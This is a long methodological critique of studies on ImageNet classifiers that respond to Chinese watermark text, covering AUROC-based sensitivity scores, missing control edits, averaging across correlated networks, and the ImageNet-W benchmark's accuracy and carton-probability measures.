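According to the paper, up to 285 of GoogLeNet's 1,000 classes are "susceptible to Chinese watermarks", and nearly all the other networks had some sensitive classes too. The 285 is hard to interpret because neither the text nor the captions give the score above which a class counts as sensitive. With a cut-off near 0.56, the threshold for statistical significance, even tiny shifts would count, while a cut-off of 0.95 would require a shift of more than two standard deviations. The only cut-off in the paper is 0.95, for units in the layer before the logits. DenseNet-161, ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet each have at least several units above it.

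The count also uses differentiability, so it includes classes whose logits fall. If any of the 285 logits counted for GoogLeNet fall, the network is more likely to predict fewer than 285 classes when an image contains Chinese text. The paper plots the class scores, with one dot per network, but doesn't give them in a table. A table of all 80,000 AUROCs would let readers apply their own cut-off and separate rises from falls.

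### What the other scripts control for

Pasting any text onto a photo disturbs the image, so without the Latin, Hindi and numeral copies, a high score for Chinese text would be very weak evidence that the network responds to Chinese in particular. If the "broom" logit rose equally for all four kinds of text, it would probably be responding to writing in general, or to any marks added to the photo.

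The controls also help to separate shortcuts from legitimate cues. Latin text can reasonably raise the "web site" logit, because ImageNet's pictures of web sites are mostly screenshots full of text. Classifying a goldfish with seven letters on it as a web site would be a fault, but a rise in the logit doesn't show that the network does this. Brooms have no such connection with Chinese characters, so even a small response of the "broom" logit to them is suspicious.

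"Monitor" is less clear-cut. Monitors often display text, so some response to text is reasonable. What needs explaining is any response to Chinese text beyond the response to Latin text. The paper ranks the classes separately for each script, which doesn't measure this difference directly. Since every photo exists in all versions, it is simple to compute. For a class output *f* and a photo *x*, the quantity is

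$$f(x + \text{Chinese}) - f(x + \text{Latin})$$

averaged over the 998 photos. It removes whatever effect the two kinds of text have in common. It works best if both strings are in the same place on a given photo, because otherwise it also picks up differences caused by position.

Edit size is another reason to compute this difference. Suppose that pasting text shifts the logit of class *i* by *s* times *u*ᵢ, where *s* is the size of the edit and *u*ᵢ is a number for the class, positive for some classes and negative for others. Doubling *s* doubles every shift, so the highest AUROCs rise and the lowest ones fall. Chinese text produced this pattern, with more extreme scores than the other scripts at both ends, but a larger edit would produce it even in a network trained on no images of Chinese characters.

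Brooms, aprons and safes led the Chinese ranking, however, which is the best evidence in the paper that the networks respond to something more specific than writing. If Chinese text had the same effect as Latin text, only larger, "web site" and "book jacket" should have led the Chinese ranking too.

### What equal font size leaves uncontrolled

Even if the networks respond to something more specific than writing, it may not be Chinese text. Strings in the same font size can take up different amounts of the photo because scripts have different proportions. A Chinese character is about as wide as it is tall, so if size 30 means 30 pixels, seven characters span about 210 pixels of the photo's 224-pixel width. Latin letters are on average about half as wide, so seven of them span roughly 105 pixels. The band of Chinese text covers about an eighth of the photo, and the band of Latin text about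 a sixteenth.

The Chinese watermark is 210 pixels wide and can move only 14 pixels sideways, so it is always nearly centred horizontally, while its vertical position is random. The Latin string can sit in the left or right half. The real watermark on cartons usually runs across the centre of the photo, so the Chinese copies resemble it in placement as well as in script.

The strings also differ in their number of strokes. The 20 most common Chinese characters average about five strokes, so a string of seven has about 35, compared with perhaps 15 for seven Latin letters. These characters are simpler than many other Chinese characters; the character for "one", for example, is a single horizontal line. The test could therefore underestimate the response to real factory watermarks if these contain more complex characters.

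Li and colleagues, who made ImageNet-W, measured how much several texts raised ResNet-50's accuracy on the 50 carton photos. A repeated Chinese word with complex characters raised it by 40 percentage points, while the simple Chinese characters for the numbers one to six raised it by 22. Korean text raised it by 34 points, Japanese by 18, and English or Arabic by 4 to 8. Each photo counts for 2 points, so the complex Chinese word and the Korean text differ by three photos.

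Korean did better than simple Chinese, which suggests that ResNet-50 responds to square characters with many strokes rather than to Chinese writing specifically. Li and colleagues similarly conclude that the effect is stronger when the text looks more like the watermark on the training cartons. The network is still using a shortcut, since such characters don't make an object a carton, but "responds to Chinese text" would be the wrong description of it. The Latin, Hindi and numeral strings in *Mark My Words* can't be used to tell which description is right.

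*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) reports similar evidence from inside another network, a VGG-16, using a watermarked ImageNet photo of a safe. The filters (the convolutional equivalent of neurons) that contributed most in the watermarked area responded to white strokes. One of them also contributed to the network's recognition of mops, whistles, screws and can openers, whose photos had similar faint white watermarks. In other photos, the same filter responded to pumas' whiskers and to spider webs.

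The controls also don't account for differences in contrast, which a network can learn to use. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a network trained to tell smiling faces from others. Every photo had a watermark in the corner, but its transparency depended on the label. The network therefore couldn't use the watermark's presence as a cue, and used its transparency instead. Heat maps of the network's decisions suggest that it sometimes ignored the mouth completely.

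The tester can control the boldness with a blending formula, which *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts* (2021) gives for watermarks meant to spoil training data:

$$x' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha)\,M x + (1-M)\,x$$

Here *x* is the photo with brightness from 0 to 1, *M* is 1 on the strokes and 0 elsewhere, and α is the opacity. At α = 0 the photo stays the same, and at α = 1 the strokes are solid white. On a stroke, the change in brightness is

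$$x' - x = \alpha\,(1 - x)$$

so it depends on the photo underneath. At half opacity, a black pixel gains 0.5 and a light grey pixel of brightness 0.9 gains only 0.05. The same white watermark is therefore ten times weaker on a pale background, and almost invisible on a product photo with a white one. Adding up this change over all the pixels gives a measure of the size of the edit, which the tester can then match between scripts.

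### Control edits that would settle it

Each of these differences needs its own control edit. The last column of the table gives the result that would indicate that the difference itself, rather than the script, caused the effect.

| Difference | Control edit | Result that would blame it |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the edit | Latin text, enlarged until its total change in brightness and its width match the Chinese string | "Broom" rises as much for the enlarged Latin text |
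| Stroke density | Invented characters made of Chinese strokes, and Korean text of the same size | "Broom" rises as much for these as for real Chinese |
| Contrast | Every script at several opacities | The scripts give the same response once their total changes in brightness are equal |
| Covered objects | The pixels under the Chinese strokes, filled with a blur of their surroundings | The logit changes as much with the blur as with white strokes |
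| Placement | The same Chinese string across the centre, along the top edge and turned on its side | The logit changes only where the string crosses the object, whatever the script |

The blurred strokes are probably the most useful of these edits, because they hide exactly the same pixels as the text without adding anything that looks like writing. They also help explain the results for classes whose logits fall. If blurred strokes lower a logit by the same amount as the text, hiding those pixels is enough to explain the fall, without assuming that the network learned to treat the watermark as evidence against the class.

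If stroke density explains the effect, so that invented characters raise the "broom" logit as much as real ones, the network doesn't recognise Chinese, but it may well have learned the shortcut from Chinese watermarks. The concept would then need a different name. The result is more damaging if the size of the edit explains the effect, because the original finding would then have little to do with the watermarks in ImageNet.

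Pasting several different strings onto each photo would also help. The original test uses one random string per photo and script, so a string that lands on the object's most recognisable part counts as much as one that lands on the sky. Averaging over five strings per photo would reduce this noise and take five times as much computation, which is still a small amount.

Nobody seems to have published a full rerun of the test on the twenty networks, with or without better controls. Later work has used pasted text for other purposes. *SwordBench* (2026), for example, pastes class names such as "church" on ImageNet photos of ten classes to study ways of altering the internal representations of CLIP and two other networks. During training, it adds each class's name to that class's photos to make the models more sensitive to watermarks. It then evaluates only on pairs of class and watermark where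 the text clearly reduces accuracy. Its results therefore reveal little about how often networks learn such shortcuts from ImageNet's own watermarks.

### Whether the classes "rely on spurious correlations"

The abstract of *Mark My Words* states that classes such as "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" "rely on spurious correlations". The test measured how well the logits separate watermarked photos from clean ones, so its results support the weaker claim that the logits respond to the watermark text.

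To see how large the gap can be, suppose the "broom" logit averages −3 on clean photos, with a standard deviation of 1, and a watermark raises it by 2. If the logits are normally distributed, the AUROC is 0.92, which would put "broom" near the top of almost any ranking of classes. But if the correct class has a logit of 15, "broom" is about one nine-millionth as probable as the correct class, so the network would still give the right answer.

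Bykov and colleagues suggest that the sensitive logits could explain the average drop of 10.6% in performance that Li and colleagues found on watermarked validation photos. That is possible, but the drop would also occur if the text simply hid parts of the objects. The sensitive logits would be a good explanation if many of the newly misclassified photos were labelled "carton" or "broom", but not if the errors were spread over similar-looking classes.

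Showing that a class relies on a spurious correlation also requires evidence that its training photos have watermarks more often than those of other classes. *Mark My Words* shows several watermarked training photos but doesn't count how many each class has. Without that count, the "apron" class's response to text might come from a real correlation with watermarks in the data, from aprons with printed slogans, or from units that tend to respond to both patterned fabric and dense strokes.

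The case is strongest for "safe", because the evidence includes an ordinary photo. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* reports that VGG-16's confidence in "safe" fell when the 20 filters most relevant to the watermark were set to zero one after another, but that the filters were not decisive for the correct answer. The watermark apparently helped the network recognise a safe that it could have recognised anyway. The experiment used one photo and one network, and some of the lost confidence may have come from strokes belonging to the safe itself, since the same filters also respond to strokes that aren't writing. Still, this result is closer to what "rely" usually means than any score from pasted text.

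For the other classes, "respond to" would have been better wording. The stronger claim may well be true, because DORA's synthetic pictures, the natural photos of brooms and the twenty networks all support it. These sources aren't fully independent, because the same group did the work and used much the same probe photos.

Recording the predicted class would have required no extra computation, since the networks already produce it. A natural extension of the test would report, for each class, how many of the 998 photos change to that class with Chinese text added, and how many do with the control text. A person could also count the watermarks in a random sample of each suspect class's training photos, in perhaps a few hours per class, to find out whether there is a correlation for the networks to rely on.

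### Dropping the sensitive units

Many people adapt ImageNet networks to their own tasks by freezing all the layers before the logits and replacing the 1,000-class output layer with a newly trained one. Sensitive units are therefore a problem even when the new task doesn't involve cartons.

In DORA, Bykov and colleagues had already found that such units can survive much more thorough retraining. They continued training all the weights of a DenseNet-121 on CheXpert, a collection of more than 220,000 chest X-rays. One neuron's AUROC for detecting Latin text fell only from 0.84 to 0.81, and a neuron for Chinese text also survived. Text therefore remained decodable from the network, but they didn't test whether it affected any diagnosis.

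*Mark My Words* proposes a repair that leaves out the most sensitive units. Bykov and colleagues used a frozen DenseNet-161, whose roughly 2,200 units each give one number per photo, and ranked the units by their differentiability for Chinese text. They then trained a new last layer to recognise the 256 classes of Caltech-256, a collection of object photos, without the top-ranked units. They did this with ten different shares of the units left out, from 0 to 50%, and each time measured the classifier's accuracy and each class output's AUROC for Chinese text.

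Dropping 0.5% of the units, about 11, greatly reduced the sensitivity of the new outputs. Dropping up to 10%, about 220 units, did not significantly change the accuracy. As more units were dropped, the AUROCs of the new classes moved closer together.

The new classes needn't have learned any correlation with watermarks for this to work. A new logit is a weighted sum of the units, so if a watermark changes unit *j* by Δ*h*ⱼ, it changes the logit of class *i* by

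$$\Delta z_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\Delta h_j$$

Training sets each unit's weights in the last layer to whatever helps with the new task. If a unit for Chinese text also responds a little to spider webs, it may receive a large weight for "spider web". Watermarks would then raise that logit even if the new training photos contain no watermarks. Removing a few units with large changes removes most of the sum.

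Differentiability isn't the ideal way to choose which units to drop, though. Suppose a watermark raises one unit by 0.01 and another by 1, and their standard deviations over clean photos are 0.003 and 1. Their differentiabilities are 0.99 and 0.76, so the method drops the first. With equal weights, however, the second changes the logit a hundred times as much. Ranking the units by the average size of *w*ᵢⱼΔ*h*ⱼ over the new classes would target the harm more directly, although it requires training the last layer once before choosing.

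The evaluation also has some gaps. Bykov and colleagues selected the units by how well they separate photos with and without Chinese text, then measured success with the same kind of score. They mention no separate photos or strings for measuring success, and no comparison with dropping 11 units at random. That comparison would probably favour their method, since 11 arbitrary units out of 2,200 are unlikely to matter much, but it would show how much of the narrowing at larger shares comes simply from having fewer units.

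Steady average accuracy can also hide a loss in a few classes. The VGG-16 filter that responded to watermarks was also useful for whiskers and spider webs, so *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* warns that removing whole filters may harm other classes. It suggests correcting only the classes for which the filter is misused. In a network with a new last layer, the tester could check the accuracy of each class separately, then set a unit's weight to zero for "safe" and keep it for "spider web".

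## Averaging a class's score across models

For each class, Bykov and colleagues averaged the AUROCs from twenty networks, then ranked the classes by this mean. This is a reasonable way to look for classes that ImageNet's photos have made sensitive to watermarks, but it is a poor guide to any particular network. The mean can also hide large effects, and it looks more precise than it is because many of the twenty networks are closely related.

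### What the mean estimates

The mean AUROC for "broom" is a guess at what another network would score if it were trained on ImageNet in one of the usual ways. The mean describes a tendency that networks share because they learned from the same photos, but it may not match any single network's score. For example, if half the networks score 0.9 and half score 0.5, the mean is 0.7.

Some evidence suggests that this tendency depends more on the training data than on the network's design. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) compares networks by error consistency, which measures how often two networks are right or wrong on the same images, beyond what chance would produce. Two ResNet-50 networks trained on different datasets agreed less than two networks of different designs both trained on ImageNet. The suggested reason is that any sufficiently flexible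 network will learn the same shortcuts from the same data. *Corner Cases* (2025) cites a similar finding, that reliance on spurious features depends more on the training data than on the training method.

But a high mean could also come from a fault in the edit. All twenty networks received the same edited photos, so if the Chinese strings disturb the "broom" output simply because they are large, all twenty scores will rise. Averaging reduces the effect of individual networks' quirks, but not the effect of a fault in the edit.

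### When opposite effects cancel

Suppose four networks have AUROCs of 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05 for a class. The watermark has a large effect in every network, raising the logit in two and lowering it in the other two. The mean AUROC is 0.50, the same as for a class whose logit doesn't depend on watermarks. The mean differentiability is 0.95, which shows the effect, but it would also be 0.95 if the logit rose in all four networks. Reporting both means and the number of networks in which the logit rises distinguishes these cases.

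Averaging differentiability has a cost, because chance can only push it above 0.5. For a class output that doesn't respond to the watermark, the expected differentiability is roughly

$$E[d] \approx 0.5 + 0.8 \times \mathrm{SE}$$

where SE is the standard error of the AUROC. For independent groups of 998 images this gives 0.51, and for groups of 50 it gives 0.55.

Averaging over more networks reduces the variance of the mean but doesn't remove this bias. With twenty independent networks, the mean differentiability of a useless class would typically be about six standard errors above 0.5, however many photos the tester used. A test against 0.5 would therefore flag nearly every class.

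A class's mean differentiability should be compared with the value that chance alone produces. In the watermark test, both groups contain the same 998 photos, so the chance value is lower than 0.51. It is about 0.503 if the rank correlation between clean and watermarked logits is 0.9. The tester can estimate the chance value by swapping the labels "clean" and "watermarked" within randomly chosen pairs, recomputing the mean differentiability, and repeating this many times. Each repetition should use the same swaps for every network, because an unusual photo may affect them all.

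Another solution is to split the photos in two. The tester uses the first half to determine whether the logit rises or falls in each network, then computes the AUROC, *A*, on the second half, replacing it with 1 − *A* if the logit fell in the first half. A useless class then averages 0.5, and opposite effects in different networks still don't cancel.

### Why twenty networks are not twenty observations

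Eleven of the twenty networks are ResNets, VGGs or DenseNets, and only two are transformers. ResNeXt and WideResNet are variants of ResNet, and Inception V3 is a successor to GoogLeNet. If one ResNet's "broom" logit responds to watermarks, the others' probably do too, so the fourth ResNet adds less information than the first.

A formula from survey statistics, due to Leslie Kish, gives the number of independent observations that *n* correlated ones are worth:

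$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between any two of them. If the scores of networks in the same family correlate at 0.7, a mean over four ResNets is about as precise as a mean over 1.3 independent networks. Even if different families were independent, the plain mean over all twenty networks would be only as precise as a mean over about ten independent ones. Grouping the ResNet variants with the ResNets, and Inception V3 with GoogLeNet, lowers that to about seven.

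Different families aren't independent either. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compared the errors of sixteen ImageNet-trained convolutional networks. They measured error consistency as

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where *c*_obs is the share of images that both networks get right or both get wrong, and *c*_exp is the share expected by chance. Two networks that are each right 80% of the time would agree in this sense on 68% of images by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is 0.5. Networks from the same family had higher values on average, but values between families were high too. The highest, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, both of which are in the watermark study.

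Recent studies have measured the loss of information in other kinds of model. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images and found them worth only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. On one benchmark, question-by-question accuracies correlated at 0.67 between models of the same family and 0.53 between models of different families. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five language models were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations.

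These figures don't carry over directly to AUROCs for watermarks. Some questions are hard for every model, which raises the correlation between errors regardless of what the models have in common. In an audit of ImageNet, the tester wants to find effects that all families learned from its photos, so there is no reason to discount them. The number of ResNets in the list is a nuisance, however, because it reflects which networks the testers happened to pick.

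### Averaging and resampling by family

The simplest remedy is to average the scores within each family and then average the family means. Suppose the eleven ResNets, VGGs and DenseNets all score 0.80 for a class, and the other nine networks all score 0.50. The plain mean is 0.665. If each of the nine counts as its own family, there are twelve families, and the mean across families is 0.575.

The margin of error changes even more. A bootstrap that draws twenty networks at random with replacement gives a 95% interval of about 0.61 to 0.73, which seems to rule out 0.5. Drawing twelve families instead, with each family's networks kept together, gives 0.50 to 0.65. Twelve families are few for a bootstrap, and they aren't a random sample of all possible designs, so even this interval is probably too narrow.

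Weighting families equally would make AlexNet, by far the oldest design in the list, count as much as four ResNets combined. Bugaud found that equal family weights can amplify weak families. One of his compromises divides each model's weight by its family's size raised to the power 0.4, so a large family still has more influence than a small one, but less than it would have in a plain mean. For ImageNet networks, the simplest approach is to report both the plain mean and the family mean. If they differ much, the result depends on the choice of networks.

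Family names are also an imperfect guide to similarity, as the match between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 suggests. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that two language models from different families made more similar errors than two models of different sizes from the same family. With 1,000 AUROCs per network, the tester can measure similarity directly by correlating the class scores of each pair of networks, then group the networks whose scores are highly correlated.

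Weighting the scores can't make up for having only two transformers. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) added a watermark shortcut to CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, and trained four network designs, including a transformer. The layers that contributed to the shortcut varied a lot between architectures and datasets. This doesn't show that transformers rely on watermarks more or less than other networks, but it is a reason to report the transformers' scores separately.

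### Four summaries of the same scores

The mean is one way to combine the scores. The table gives invented AUROCs for four classes in five unrelated models, with four summaries of each class's scores. A class's average rank is the mean of its ranks within each model, where 1 is the highest score. The best value of each summary is in bold.

| Class | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Mean | Median | Models above 0.70 | Average rank |
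|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | **0.786** | 0.65 | 2 of 5 | 2.6 |
| Lamp | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.710 | **0.85** | 3 of 5 | 2.4 |
| Drum | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.676 | 0.72 | **4 of 5** | 3.0 |
| Sled | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.764 | 0.80 | 3 of 5 | **2.0** |

Each summary ranks a different class first. Kettle has the highest mean because of two very high scores. Lamp has the highest median, which would stay the same if its two scores of 0.50 fell to zero. Drum exceeds the threshold in four models, the most of any class, but only slightly, and its count would drop to zero with a threshold of 0.75.

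Sled has the best average rank because it is never last and usually first or second. Ranks have the advantage of not changing when a watermark raises all of a model's AUROCs without altering their order. However, some class always ranks first, even if watermarks affect none of them. With 1,000 classes, many with AUROCs near 0.5, a difference of 0.01 could also move a class by a hundred places.

The two most useful statistics for auditing a dataset are the share of model families that score above a threshold and the family-averaged mean. The share estimates how often training on these photos produces a model in which the class is sensitive to the concept, and the mean shows how large the effect tends to be. The threshold should come from the control edits, and classes whose logits fall need a separate count of the families that score below a matching low threshold. Publishing every network's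 score in a plot or table lets readers see whether a middling mean comes from networks with similar scores or from one group with high scores and another with low scores.

A tester choosing one model should look at each candidate's own scores, since all four summaries are irrelevant to that choice. For recognising lamps, they would prefer model 1 or 2, even though lamp has the highest median of any class. They would avoid both models for recognising kettles.

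### How much equally accurate models can differ

The twenty networks show what common designs happen to do. A different approach starts from the data and considers how much, or how little, any accurate model could rely on a feature. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, first define the reliance of a single model *f* on a feature:

$$\mathrm{MR}(f) = \frac{\text{expected loss of } f \text{ with the feature's value taken from another random example}}{\text{expected loss of } f \text{ on ordinary examples}}$$

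Loss measures how bad a model's predictions are. A model reliance of 1 means that scrambling the feature leaves the loss unchanged, and 2 means that it doubles the loss. A Rashomon set contains every model in a chosen class whose loss is at most ε above that of a reference model. It is named after the film in which four witnesses give different accounts of one event. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance in the set.

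If the highest reliance in the range is low, no accurate model relies heavily on the feature, and the tester can discard it with little loss. If the lowest is high, every accurate model relies heavily on the feature, so switching to another accurate model won't remove the dependence. A watermark would probably have a low minimum and a higher maximum, since cartons are recognisable without factory names. In that case, a model could in principle avoid the shortcut without losing accuracy.

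Model class reliance measures how much worse the predictions get, while AUROC measures a response in the logit, so model class reliance isn't a range of AUROCs. Reliance also depends on the test images. None of ImageNet's 50 validation images of cartons has the Chinese watermark, so swapping its presence or absence among them would change nothing, and every network would have a reliance of exactly 1.

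Computing the range is harder. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) lists every good tree and finds the minimum and maximum reliance among them, but nobody can list every good neural network, and Fisher and colleagues left that case open. The lowest and highest scores among the twenty ImageNet networks don't give the range, because AlexNet is much less accurate than the others and the list omits countless good networks that nobody has trained. If the tester keeps only networks of similar accuracy, the full range of reliance is at least as wide as the range among those networks.

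Studies of image models suggest that similarly accurate models can vary widely in how much they rely on a feature. In *Variable Importance Clouds*, Dong and Rudin (2019) passed 1,572 ImageNet photos of cats and dogs through a frozen VGG16, then sampled 417 almost equally accurate classifiers that used its features. These classifiers differed only in how they weighted the frozen features, yet they relied on the four most important ones to noticeably different degrees.

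Retraining a whole network from a new random start also changes its behaviour. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 small ResNets that differed only in random factors such as the initial weights. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of accuracy within a pool was about half a percentage point or less. Yet for up to about half of the test images, at least two of the near-best networks predicted different classes. An image counts even if only one network differs from the rest, so this doesn't mean that two typical networks disagree on half of the images. But the watermark study has only one trained copy of each design, so a difference between its ResNet-50 and its VGG-16 may be partly due to randomness in training. Apicella and colleagues recommend reporting the standard deviation across models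 beside any averaged heat map, and the same advice applies to an averaged AUROC.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, use such differences to choose a model. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, such as "stripes", and then derives the class from them, so its reliance on each concept is easy to read. The team trained ten models together and rewarded them for using different concepts while staying accurate. On animal photos, one model gave the concept "jungle" a large weight when recognising deer, while another of similar accuracy gave it less. This training makes the models vary more than ordinary ones would, but networks that differed only in their random starting weights also varied. Their lists of ten most important concepts together contained 43 distinct concepts, compared with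 59 for the new method.

A user worried about jungle backgrounds can therefore pick another model instead of retraining. The same could work for watermarks if several networks are equally accurate and their scores differ by more than chance. Feng and colleagues warn that being able to choose a model also makes cherry-picking easier, and suggest fixing the selection rule in advance and reporting all the models. The tester should also measure the chosen network again on new photos, because the lowest of twenty scores is usually low partly by luck.

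## Measuring changes in accuracy and predicted probability

A network's "broom" output can have a high AUROC for detecting watermarks even if the network never mistakes anything for a broom. Someone who uses only the network's answers needs to know how often the concept changes the predicted class and how much it changes the probabilities. Two benchmarks from 2023 measure these effects. ImageNet-W adds a watermark to photos of every class, and Spurious ImageNet consists of real photos that contain a misleading cue but not the object.

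### The ImageNet-W measures

To make ImageNet-W, Li and colleagues wrote the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times across the middle of all 50,000 ImageNet validation photos. The text is white and half transparent, and its six characters span almost the full width of the photo. It is the same text in the same place on every photo, unlike in the twenty-network test. Four measures compare a network's results on the clean and watermarked photos:

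- The IN-W Gap is the accuracy on the watermarked photos minus the accuracy on the clean ones, over all 1,000 classes.
- The Carton Gap is the same difference for the 50 photos of cartons alone.
- The overall change in carton probability is the rise in the mean probability of "carton" over all 50,000 photos.
- The change in carton probability on cartons is the same rise over the 50 carton photos.

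A network that ignored the watermark would score zero on all four measures. A rise in overall accuracy would also indicate reliance on the watermark, so the best IN-W Gap is zero, not the highest possible number. The table gives some of the results in percentage points.

| Network | IN-W Gap | Carton probability, all photos | Carton Gap | Carton probability, cartons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | −26.7 | +7.56 | +40 | +42.46 |
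| ResNet-50, pre-trained without labels (MoCo v3) | −20.7 | +2.94 | +44 | +44.37 |
| ViT-L/16, a vision transformer | −6.2 | +0.82 | +34 | +32.57 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, original training data | −4.4 | +0.01 | +12 | +1.75 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | −4.9 | +0.03 | +12 | +13.76 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, LAION-2B | −3.6 | +0.03 | +16 | +12.01 |

ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, the largest loss among the 19 networks in the main comparison. The average loss was 10.7 points, and the average Carton Gap was 26.7 points. These averages depend heavily on which networks are included. Seven of the networks are ResNet-50s trained in different ways, and they lost about 19 points on average, compared with about 6 for the other twelve.

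The CLIP networks had smaller gaps. They choose the class whose name best matches the photo and weren't trained on ImageNet's labels, so they can't have learned the shortcut from ImageNet's labelled photos of cartons. But Li and colleagues also found watermarked cartons in LAION, a public collection of captioned web images used to train some CLIP networks.

### Where the lost accuracy went

Probably at least half of ResNet-50's new errors are confusions with classes other than carton, so the carton shortcut doesn't explain the whole 26.7-point loss in accuracy. The network's mean carton probability rose by only 7.56 points, to 7.63%. To explain the whole loss, the network would have to classify at least 26.7% of the photos as cartons, with an average carton probability of no more than 29% on those photos, which is low for a predicted class. If the average were 60%, the network would classify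 at most 13% of the photos as cartons, and it had already misclassified some of those without the watermark.

Those errors could occur because the text hides objects or because other classes respond to Chinese text, and results for other texts help a little to separate these explanations. Twelve Latin letters, which span about the same width as the six Chinese characters, lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 5.5 points. The Chinese numerals from one to six lowered it by 6.1 points, Korean text by 12.3, and the benchmark's own text by 26.6. Text across the middle of a photo therefore seems to lower accuracy by about 6 points even if it looks little like the factory watermark, and the other 20 or so points lost with the benchmark's text depend on its appearance.

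The shortcut may not have caused all 20. The benchmark's six characters look more like the factory watermarks than the six numerals do, but they also cover more of the object, with 57 strokes in total compared with 19.

The IN-W Gap is thus a poor measure of the carton shortcut. ViT-L/16 has nearly the same Carton Gap as ResNet-50 but lost less than a quarter as much overall accuracy. The original CLIP network lost 4.4 points while its mean carton probability hardly changed, so almost none of its new errors can be carton predictions. The carton photos themselves also have little effect on overall accuracy. ResNet-50 classified 20 more of them correctly with the watermark, which raises its accuracy over 50,000 photos by only 0.04 points.

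A small change in accuracy doesn't rule out dependence either. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes networks trained to tell horses from zebras, with a watermark as a cue for zebras. With 25% watermarking in the training data, the watermark changed test accuracy by only 3.6 points, although it already ranked between second and third of twelve image parts in the heat maps. With more watermarking, the change reached 50 points. At that point, the network relied only on the watermark and classified every photo without one as a horse.

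### Fifty photos of cartons

The Carton Gap measures the shortcut more directly, but it is calculated from only 50 photos. CLIP's gap of 12 percentage points is a net gain of six photos. If six photos went from wrong to right and none went the other way, chance alone would produce a result this lopsided about 3% of the time. If seven improved and one got worse, the gap would still be 12, but that probability would be about 7%. CLIP's gaps of 12 and 16 differ by only two photos, too few to rank the networks.

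A network's accuracy on clean cartons also limits how large its gap can be. ResNet-50 classified 48% of them correctly, so its gap couldn't exceed 52 percentage points. A network that classified 90% correctly couldn't have a gap above 10 points, however strongly its carton output responded to the watermark. Some of the smaller gaps among more accurate networks may therefore reflect better recognition of clean cartons. Publishing the clean carton accuracy beside each gap would make this easy to check.

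Li and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNetV2, a newer test set with only ten photos of cartons. ResNet-50's Carton Gap rose from 40 to 70, while those of the two CLIP ViT-L/14 networks fell from 12 to 0. Those two networks' mean carton probability still rose on the ten photos, by 4.2 and 9.4 points. Probability is the more sensitive measure here because it can change without altering a prediction.

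A weakness of measuring the change in predicted probability is that the result depends on how confident a network is in general. Suppose only two classes matter, and a watermark raises the carton logit from 2 below the other class's logit to 2 above it. The carton probability rises from 12% to 88%, or 76 points. In a network whose logits are all half as large, the watermark still switches the prediction to carton, but the probability rises only from 27% to 73%, or 46 points. A difference in confidence may partly explain why two CLIP networks with the same Carton Gap of 12 have probability changes of 1.75 and 13.76.

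### When repairing one shortcut strengthens another

A network that stops using the watermark may rely on another shortcut instead, a problem Li and colleagues called the Whac-A-Mole dilemma. Their best evidence comes from UrbanCars, a set of composite images they made to study it. Each image shows a car on a background with another object beside it, and the task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and the object each match the type of car in 95% of the 8,000 training images.

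An ordinary network reached 97.6% accuracy on images with the same mix. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background didn't match the car, 11.2 when only the object didn't, and 69.2 when neither matched. One repair method discards training images until the object no longer predicts the type of car. This removed the loss from mismatched objects, but the loss from mismatched backgrounds rose to 60.2 points.

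The size of the balanced training set makes this less surprising. Balancing the objects leaves about 800 of the 8,000 images, and the background still matches the car in 95% of them. The number of counterexamples, images with a mismatched background, therefore falls from about 400 to 40. Balancing the background as well brought both losses below 5 points, but it left only about 80 training images, and accuracy on the usual mix fell to 71.1%.

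The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. One ResNet-50 was trained on photos whose textures had been replaced with those of paintings, to make it rely less on texture. It lost only 4 points of accuracy on such photos, compared with 69 for the ordinary network, but its Carton Gap was 52 instead of 40. The paper suggests that replacing the textures preserves the watermark's strokes and sometimes makes them stand out more. That is plausible, but the increase in the Carton Gap amounts to six photos, and the network lost less accuracy overall on ImageNet-W (17.3 points) than the ordinary network did. Several other increases that the paper counts as amplified shortcuts each amount to a single carton photo. The paper also reports two IN-W Gaps for the training method Mixup, −18.6 and −12.3, with the same clean accuracy and Carton Gap, so small differences between methods should be interpreted with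 caution.

Adding random Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters to the training photos works well against the watermark itself. When Li and colleagues retrained ResNet-50's last layer this way, the overall accuracy loss fell from 25.4 to 5.8 points and the Carton Gap from 30 to 14. Their own method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer for each known shortcut and one for ordinary photos, then weights them by the kind of change it detects in the image. It reduced the Carton Gap to 10, as well as the accuracy losses from changed textures and backgrounds. The method needs a list of shortcuts in advance and could increase the model's reliance on one that isn't listed.

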